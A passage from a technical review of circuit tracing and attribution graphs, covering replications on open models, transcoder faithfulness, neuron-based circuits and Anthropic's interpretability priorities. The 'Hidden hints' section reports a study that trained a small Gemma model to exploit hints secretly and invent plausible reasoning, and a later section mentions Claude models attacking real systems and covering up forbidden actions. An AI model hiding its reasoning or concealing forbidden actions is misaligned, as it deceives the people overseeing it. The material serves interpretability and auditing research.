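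The feature method beat the DeepSeek model by six cases. Some of the correct labels also came from a language model that agreed with people only 79% to 84% of the time, so the two methods are about equally good on this evidence. The feature method beat the probe by a larger margin, and it needs no labelled failures for training. But it examines only the reading step. If the model failed to save a fact, that happened in an earlier run, so the features active during reading give only indirect evidence of the failure. Accuracy was also lower in the other two models, at 57.1% for Qwen-3-4B and 70.4% for Qwen-3-14B.

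Strengthening the write and read features didn't reliably improve recall. In Qwen-3-8B, the share of facts recalled rose from 90.0% to at most 93.2%. In Qwen-3-4B, multiplying the features by five cut the share from 83.8% to 21.8%. In Qwen-3-14B, switching the features off raised the share from 92.2% to 96.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these features extract facts.

### Concepts that don't appear in the next word

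An ordinary attribution graph explains the next token, so it can miss something that the model represents but doesn't express. For example, a model may recognise an insult quoted in a harassment report and still continue the report in neutral language. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore traced graphs back from a linear probe instead of an output token. The probe is a direction **θ** in the model's internal space, and its score is

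$$S = \boldsymbol{\theta}^{T}\mathbf{x}_\ell$$

where **x**_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ. A high score means that the probe detects the concept. The rest of the method is unchanged, because this score, like a logit, is a single number that a backward pass can trace to its sources.

The researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, they drew one graph for the probe and one for the next token, then separately removed the features found only in the probe graph and those found only in the token graph. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features changed the next token every time but barely affected the score.

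The separation was less clear for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features reduced the score by less than a third and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama, it had almost no effect on the score. This result doesn't fit Palit and colleagues' description of the effects as consistent across the two models. Part of the separation may also be automatic, since features in layers after the probe can't affect its score. None of the experiment's four conditions removed random features.

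They also found that the structure of a graph predicts how accurate its probe is. They averaged 35 measures of the graphs for each combination of concept and layer in Gemma. A model trained on these averages ranked the probes by accuracy with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer number.

This baseline is too easy to beat. Palit and colleagues kept each combination of concept and layer entirely in the training set or the test set, but neighbouring layers for the same concept could still be in different sets. A toxicity probe at layer 15 is probably about as accurate as one at layer 14, and their graphs are probably similar too. Predicting accuracy for a concept the model hadn't seen would be a harder test. The experiments on removing features are better evidence that tracing from a probe is useful, at least for toxicity.

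### Circuits that start from an image

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to prompts that contain an image. They used the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, in which a separate encoder turns each image into 256 tokens that the language model processes along with the text. They trained PLTs for all 34 layers of the language model on 360,000 examples, 60% of which included an image.

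The graphs begin at the image tokens, so they don't explain the image encoder. Features are also harder to label because an image token can't be read like a word. Yang and colleagues therefore used the encoder's attention patterns to estimate which parts of a picture each token represents, and had human experts build the final circuits.

Yang and colleagues report that features combining what something looks like with what it means appear only in the higher layers. They also describe circuits for arithmetic with pictures and for the association between Mars and the space shuttle. In one experiment, they transplanted part of a circuit into another with a similar function. These case studies extend the method to a new kind of input. But they ran their interventions on the replacement model and judged the effects by inspection. Anthropic intervened on the original model, which is a stricter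 test of whether a circuit is real.

### Hidden hints and other safety-related results

Several of Anthropic's best-known results concern safety: refusals, invented answers, unfaithful reasoning and hidden goals. A small open model may not show these behaviours, but researchers can train it to. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used reinforcement learning to train an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without admitting it. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them. It never mentioned the hints and made up plausible reasoning for its answers.

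This resembles the case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a user's suggested answer, but Singhal and Kumar used a different technique. They looked for places where Google DeepMind's CLTs, trained on the original Gemma model, failed to reproduce the retrained model's activations. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, near the end of the model. Two features were active in the retrained model on every prompt they tested, but never in the original.

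The method shows where training changed the model, but not how a hint leads to an answer. It also couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format. The signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change. The pattern of failures was nearly the same for correct and misleading hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but the two patterns would also look alike if most of the change had nothing to do with hints. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour could use this method to learn that training had changed a model, but would need another method to find out whether the change was dangerous.

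Reasoning models often write "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used circuit-tracer's code to trace what produces this word, with features trained to capture what reasoning training had changed in the model's MLPs. The largest contributors were features that promote words for backtracking, and some of their input came from features that respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt. This suggests that "Wait" may sometimes be a habit triggered by the format of the conversation, so its appearance in written reasoning doesn't show that the model found an error.

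Yang and colleagues examined one kind of hallucination, involving a picture of a six-fingered hand. Their example concerns how a model interprets an image, so it doesn't test Anthropic's explanation of invented answers, in which familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Researchers have also studied refusal in open models, and open transcoders for instruction-tuned models give them another way to study it.

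### Labelling graphs with a language model

Labelling and grouping the features in a graph can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to do both. It described each feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or removed groups in a final pass. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

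Patel and colleagues checked their automatic groups against human annotations of 15 graphs from circuit-tracer. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick out the only one of ten features that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. In another test, it had to identify texts that activate features in the group, and it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups. Scores for random groups were much lower on both tests.

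The higher score on the first test doesn't mean the automatic groups are better. GPT-5 mini grouped features by their written descriptions, and the test also relied on written descriptions. A person may group features that play the same role in a graph even though their descriptions differ, which would lower the score on this test.

Patel and colleagues then made graphs for 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This extends the Dallas result to countries. GPT-5 mini could see the question and the model's likely answers, which gave strong clues about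 what to look for, but the interventions suggest that the supernodes it found do affect the answer.

Questions without a known answer better test whether automation can lead to discoveries. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would have cost roughly $50 at the lower price. A stronger model picked ten for review, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma predicted "Fork" after the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". The graph contained features for rivers, although the text doesn't mention water.

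Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead to "Fork of the Flathead River", which it wrote when they let it continue. But "North Fork" is a common river name, so river features could promote "Fork" without any plan for the later words. Distinguishing these explanations would require interventions like those researchers used to study planning in Qwen-3.

The annotator ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features. It can save a researcher time on a graph about facts. On arithmetic, though, its labels were too coarse to show the mechanism that earlier work had found, so someone still has to read the graph to work out how a calculation happens. Other tools use more of the graph's structure. Lin and colleagues describe one by Michael Kenney that searches Neuronpedia graphs for small patterns of connections, a technique borrowed from biology.

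### Choosing fewer features to interpret

Researchers can also save work by selecting fewer features before anyone labels them. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, developed a way to do this for CLTs. It compares a normal prompt with an altered one that should change the answer, and gives feature *f* at position *t* the score

$$S(f,t) = \sum_{s}\left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{T} \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

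Here Δ*a_f* is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and *W_f^(s)* is the vector the feature writes to location *s*. The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change at that location affects the result *L*, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A feature scores highly if its activation changes between the prompts and its output pushes the result in one direction.

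The score rates each feature separately, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. Chen and colleagues therefore re-rank the features near the cutoff. They measure how much of the original behaviour each one restores together with an already selected feature, then subtract what the two restore individually. Features that restore more in combination than separately move up the list.

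They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B with open CLTs from circuit-tracer's developers. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With 50 features per prompt, the method matched the original model's predictions about as well as the other methods did with 75, so a third fewer features would need labelling. The gain was small compared with the variation between prompts. On Gemma, another method, which tests features by changing them directly, did equally well with 50 features but improved little with more.

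Fifty features restored only 30% of the original preference for the right name in Llama and 34% in Gemma. Using 200 features raised this to 43% and 55%. A short list is quicker to label, but on this task even 200 features per prompt would leave about half of the behaviour unexplained.

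## Whether the graphs show the model's own computation

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so two teams can get the same graph for a prompt and both be wrong about the original model. Transcoders are trained to match each MLP's output with few active features, but not to reach that output by the same steps. Teams that train similar transcoders on similar text may therefore introduce the same distortion, which would make their graphs agree.

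In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) calls the missing property mechanistic faithfulness. He compares the problem to sorting, where different programs can produce the same sorted list by different procedures. Two mechanisms that agree on familiar inputs may behave differently on unfamiliar ones, and people study mechanisms in large part to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

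The replacement score can't detect when a transcoder leaves out a step the model takes. Zhuo and colleagues treat the score as a measure of how much of the computation a graph explains, which is right only if the features correspond to the model's steps. Leaving out a step might even raise the score, because a shorter path has fewer places for errors to enter.

### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

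*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, examines the problem in a tiny model whose weights the researchers set by hand, so that they knew the true mechanism. The model computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when the two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

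$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, then *e* and *h* are both 1 and *i* is 1, meaning "true". If only one pair differs, the sum *e* + *f* + *g* + *h* is 1 and *i* is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on the 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the results for both layers directly. The other four activated when a pair matched, and they cancelled the corresponding outputs.

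A graph made with this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer. The real model can't work that way, because cutting the connection between its two layers destroys the answer. PLTs trained on the same model did show second-layer activity, but only on inputs for which the answer is true.

The table counts the active units in each version. The neuron counts follow from the equations. The last column is for the sparsest lookup table that would work, which has one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron.

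| Inputs | Number of inputs | Original neurons (first + second layer) | Trained CLT | Sparsest lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 + 0 | 2 or 3 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 + 0 | 2 or 3 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | about 2 | 0.75 |

When the answer is true, the CLT uses one feature and the model uses three neurons. On the other inputs, the CLT has more active units than the model, so it is no sparser on average. The experiment shows that a CLT can skip a step without losing accuracy. The further claim that training rewards skipping depends on an argument about how the sparsity penalty works.

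An active CLT feature can write to every later layer with little or no extra sparsity penalty. TopK counts only active features, so the extra writing adds nothing to the count. Anthropic's JumpReLU penalty also depends on the size of a feature's decoder, but it treats the decoder vectors for all layers as one long vector. Four vectors of length 1 then have a combined length of √4 = 2, so the penalty for one feature that writes to four layers is about half that for four features that write to one layer each. The last column of the table gives an idea of how much sparsity a CLT could gain from early features that write far ahead.

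Readers raised several objections to this argument. One was that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter which circuit the CLT shows. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, and the model used two steps. Another reader wanted a test on inputs outside the training set. If *a* = 3, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, then *e* is 3 and *i* is 2, so the model outputs "true" although *c* and *d* match. A lookup table built for inputs of ±1 would not necessarily make the same mistake. The researchers liked the idea but pointed out that agreement on such inputs wouldn't prove faithfulness either, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

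The most direct fix would be to penalize each decoder vector separately, which removes the reduction in the penalty. Someone who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

### Where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders disagree

The same researchers looked for signs of skipped steps in real models. In GPT-2 Small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs with matching training had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, they compared Google DeepMind's PLTs with a CLT from circuit-tracer's developers. Contributions to the model's top answer built up evenly from layer to layer with the PLTs, but nearly all came from the first two layers with the CLT.

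Neither pattern proves that the CLTs are wrong. Anthropic designed CLTs to represent a persistent concept once, near the layer where it first appears, so features should shift towards the early layers even if the CLT is faithful. But a concept that persists through ten layers looks the same in the graph as a shortcut that bypasses ten layers of the model's computation.

A case study shows how much an analyst's conclusion can depend on the choice of transcoder. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT software licence. In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This suggests that the model relies partly on general grammar and partly on memorisation. The CLT graph has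 no equivalent of the verb-list features, and its main features connect mostly to the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

The researchers tested the verb-list features outside the licence. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Changing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is fairly good evidence that the features correspond to something general in Gemma that the CLT left out. It doesn't establish that the model needs them to recite the MIT licence, and the researchers accept that the CLT may be right about that prompt. One commenter thought the example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features, but a single example can't show how often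 this happens.

CLT graphs for both Haiku and Gemma-2-2B contain Texas features, even though CLTs are biased toward jumping directly from Dallas to Austin. The intermediate step is more credible because CLTs tend to hide such steps. Anthropic also reported a direct path from Dallas to Austin in Haiku, but the CLT itself could have created that path. The two-step route is therefore better supported than the shortcut.

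### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

Olah found a different kind of unfaithfulness in an even simpler model, which replaces each number in a list with its absolute value:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists finds this solution without help. Olah then made one particular list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises *p* and writes *p*:

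$$y \mathrel{+}= p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x-b)$$

The new feature replaces the three active features that the true mechanism needs on *p*, one for each non-zero number. The original model processes *p* like any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model hasn't.

A small change to the input reveals the error. Suppose λ = 1 and *b* = 2, so the feature equals 3 − 2 = 1 on *p* and gives the correct output. If the first number falls to 0.5, the model returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the memorising feature falls to 0.5 and gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This wrongly implies that the model's second and third outputs depend on its first input.

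Olah's proposed repair is to penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the real layer's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features came out slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model. If a concept is spread over several neurons that also serve other concepts, the true Jacobian contains side effects that a clean explanation should leave out.

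He also argues that transcoders can't be too wrong about the computation, because they must match the real model after every layer. Similarly, a sorting program forced to match another's memory at each step would probably have to use the same procedure. This argument seems weaker for CLTs, since the CLT in the Boolean model matched both layers exactly and still left out a step.

Web text contains many repeated passages, such as the MIT licence. The CLT shows the licence as pure memorisation, which could be because the CLT skips steps in Gemma's computation, because the CLT itself memorised the licence, or because Gemma did.

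### Features that survive retraining

If a transcoder captures the model's own mechanisms, retraining it from a different random start should give the same features. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, one of circuit-tracer's developers, tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had a feature with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors.

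In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 were stable. In those with a million, only 22,000 were stable, and these accounted for 13.7% of all feature activity. Most stable features in the narrower transcoders were what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which closely copy a single neuron in the original MLP. Many of the others had stayed close to their random starting values. Much of a TopK transcoder evidently depends on chance, although the criterion is strict, so two teams could still find features with similar labels but different vectors.

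They also compared the Jacobian of Google DeepMind's transcoder for the same layer with that of the real MLP. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The features that copy neurons scored as high on their own as the whole transcoder, while the rest scored about 0.05. By this test, nearly all the transcoder's faithfulness comes from the features that copy neurons.

This is more encouraging for graphs than it may seem, because neuron features are common in the parts of graphs that people read most often. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested. They also cover a second behaviour that Anthropic had studied in Haiku, how a model predicts when to start a new line. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for position within a line each followed the activity of a single neuron.

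Preliminary results for CLTs are worse. In open CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the argument about skipped steps, but cross-layer features could also represent concepts that several layers compute together, which no single neuron would match.

### Addition and lost geometry

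Addition is the clearest case in which attribution graphs and other methods have produced different accounts of the same task. In the joint review of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and others that some models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs have instead shown lookup-table features for particular combinations of inputs, much like the narrow features Goodfire found in GPT-2.

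A helix winds around a circle while advancing in one direction. If one turn covers ten numbers, each number *n* is at an angle of 36*n* degrees, and all numbers with the same last digit share an angle. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, a model could add the angles for 6 and 9, which are 216° and 324°. The total is 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the angle for 5. This rule works for every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair.

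Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures of this kind. Training a transcoder preserves the information in the MLP's output but not the arrangement of numbers relative to one another. A rule that covers all pairs of digits is also hard to express with only a few active features. A set of narrow features, each covering a small part of the circle, can give the right output on every prompt.

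The two accounts may be less opposed than they appear. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose responses repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three open transcoders. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. So the transcoders had kept at least part of the periodic structure, which is visible only when a researcher compares many sums.

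The helix describes how a model arranges numbers, but doesn't by itself prove that the model uses this arrangement to add. A lookup feature in a graph shows what could have produced the answer to one sum. The drop in accuracy is evidence that Llama depends on particular components, however they are best described. None of these results settles how Haiku adds, since the helix and neuron studies used other models.

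### Frozen attention, error nodes and single prompts

Anthropic's original graphs hold attention patterns fixed. By the time of the joint review, Anthropic had extended its method to these patterns, but nobody had reproduced the extension on an open model. The OpenMOSS method on Neuronpedia now partly addresses this for Qwen-3-1.7B.

An attention score is the product of a query vector at one position and a key vector at another. If each is a sum of contributions from features, the score splits into pairs:

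$$q^{T}k=\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)^{T}\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j q_i^{T}k_j$$

A large term means that feature *i* at the later position and feature *j* at the earlier one together increased the attention between the two positions. Lin and colleagues report that the explorer lists the strongest individual features as well as these pairs. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the pairs could show whether the model found "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". The method replaces attention with sparse units, just as transcoders replace MLPs, so it raises the same question about faithfulness.

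*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a different approach, retraining the model to use less attention. In ten graphs, the retrained GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the ordinary version to account for 90% of the attention's effect. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, so a researcher who wants to know what the ordinary GPT-2 does would have to show that retraining did not change the mechanism.

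Larger transcoders and fine-tuning have not removed the error nodes, and each graph still covers only one prompt. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods for getting closer to a general rule. WeightLens looks for unusually strong connections between features in the weights, which are the same for every input, then checks that the words indicated by these connections do activate the feature. CircuitLens collects 100 texts that activate a feature, from weakly to strongly, traces what activated it in each, and groups the texts by how many causes they share. Two texts with causes {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two of four causes, a similarity of 0.5. A feature that responds to two unrelated patterns should produce two groups.

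WeightLens works for features that respond to particular words, but not for those that depend on context. CircuitLens handles context but explains only one feature at a time. Neither method turns a graph for the prompt 36 + 59 into an explanation of how the model adds, and both take the transcoder's features as given.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers could avoid many of these doubts by drawing circuits from the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, argues for this approach. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the paper showed that attribution applied directly to neurons can, in some settings, find circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features.

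Looking only at strong activations partly addresses polysemanticity. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the 50 most active neurons in a layer and treated positive and negative activity as two separate units. At the top of their activation range, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. At lower activations, they responded to a mixture of things, and transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret.

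Neurons are also poor at representing very specific concepts. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was specific to the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons in layer 22 that each have other uses. Transcoder features combine a few neurons into something that responds only to red. This is easier to interpret, but it is uncertain whether the model uses the combination as a unit.

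Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further, concluding that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Three of the five researchers, Curt Tigges, Thomas McGrath and Owen Lewis, had signed the joint review of circuit tracing a year earlier. Cammarata's companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image model, and Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in its late layers to flaws in the model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He presents the claim about networks in general as a working hypothesis.

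Neuron circuits remove one source of error, because every node is a real part of the model. An analyst can still label a neuron incorrectly, and the attribution method has to simplify the nonlinear steps between neurons. Neuron circuits are most useful as a check on transcoder graphs. If both kinds of graph contain a step representing Texas, a distortion shared by the transcoders can't explain why the step appears in both.

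### What interventions can confirm

Defenders of circuit tracing, including Lindsey and colleagues, treat a graph only as a source of hypotheses to test. A distorted graph can still suggest a true hypothesis. For example, the swaps between US state capitals succeeded far more often with the labelled features than with random ones, and that result holds no matter how many steps the CLT left out.

However, interventions test what a feature does more reliably than what activates it. According to the graph for *p*, suppressing Olah's memorising feature will reduce the output from (1, 1, 1) to zero. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the real model's output has that effect, so the prediction holds even though the model contains no such feature. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to change one input and see which outputs change with it.

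The Boolean model needs a similar test, in which a researcher blocks the second layer from reading the first layer's results. According to the CLT graph, the model should still produce the answer, but it doesn't. The study of unfaithful CLTs recommends this kind of experiment to tell whether several layers are repeating one concept or carrying out separate steps. The experiment is harder in a real language model, where one layer's results aren't stored in a separate place that a researcher can block.

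Many of the published experiments on open models only change features and measure how the answer changes. Hanna and Ameisen's study of "an accountant" also separated the features' direct effects from those that pass through other features. Repeating the Dallas experiment with this separation and random-feature controls would test the two-step claim better than another successful swap from Austin to Sacramento.

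### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which invented circuit tracing, had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of detail.

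Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 later that month, so a lab can change its priorities and continue to support open tools.

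The update is a judgement about where effort will be useful. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, which is a reason to doubt that graphs of single prompts will add up to a full explanation of a network. The update isn't evidence against any particular graph, since whether Gemma-2-2B uses a Texas step doesn't depend on what Anthropic studies next. It may mean that outside groups will have to make repairs such as Jacobian matching.

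Faithfulness is also a problem for newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. They have released versions for open models. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their case studies with independent methods.
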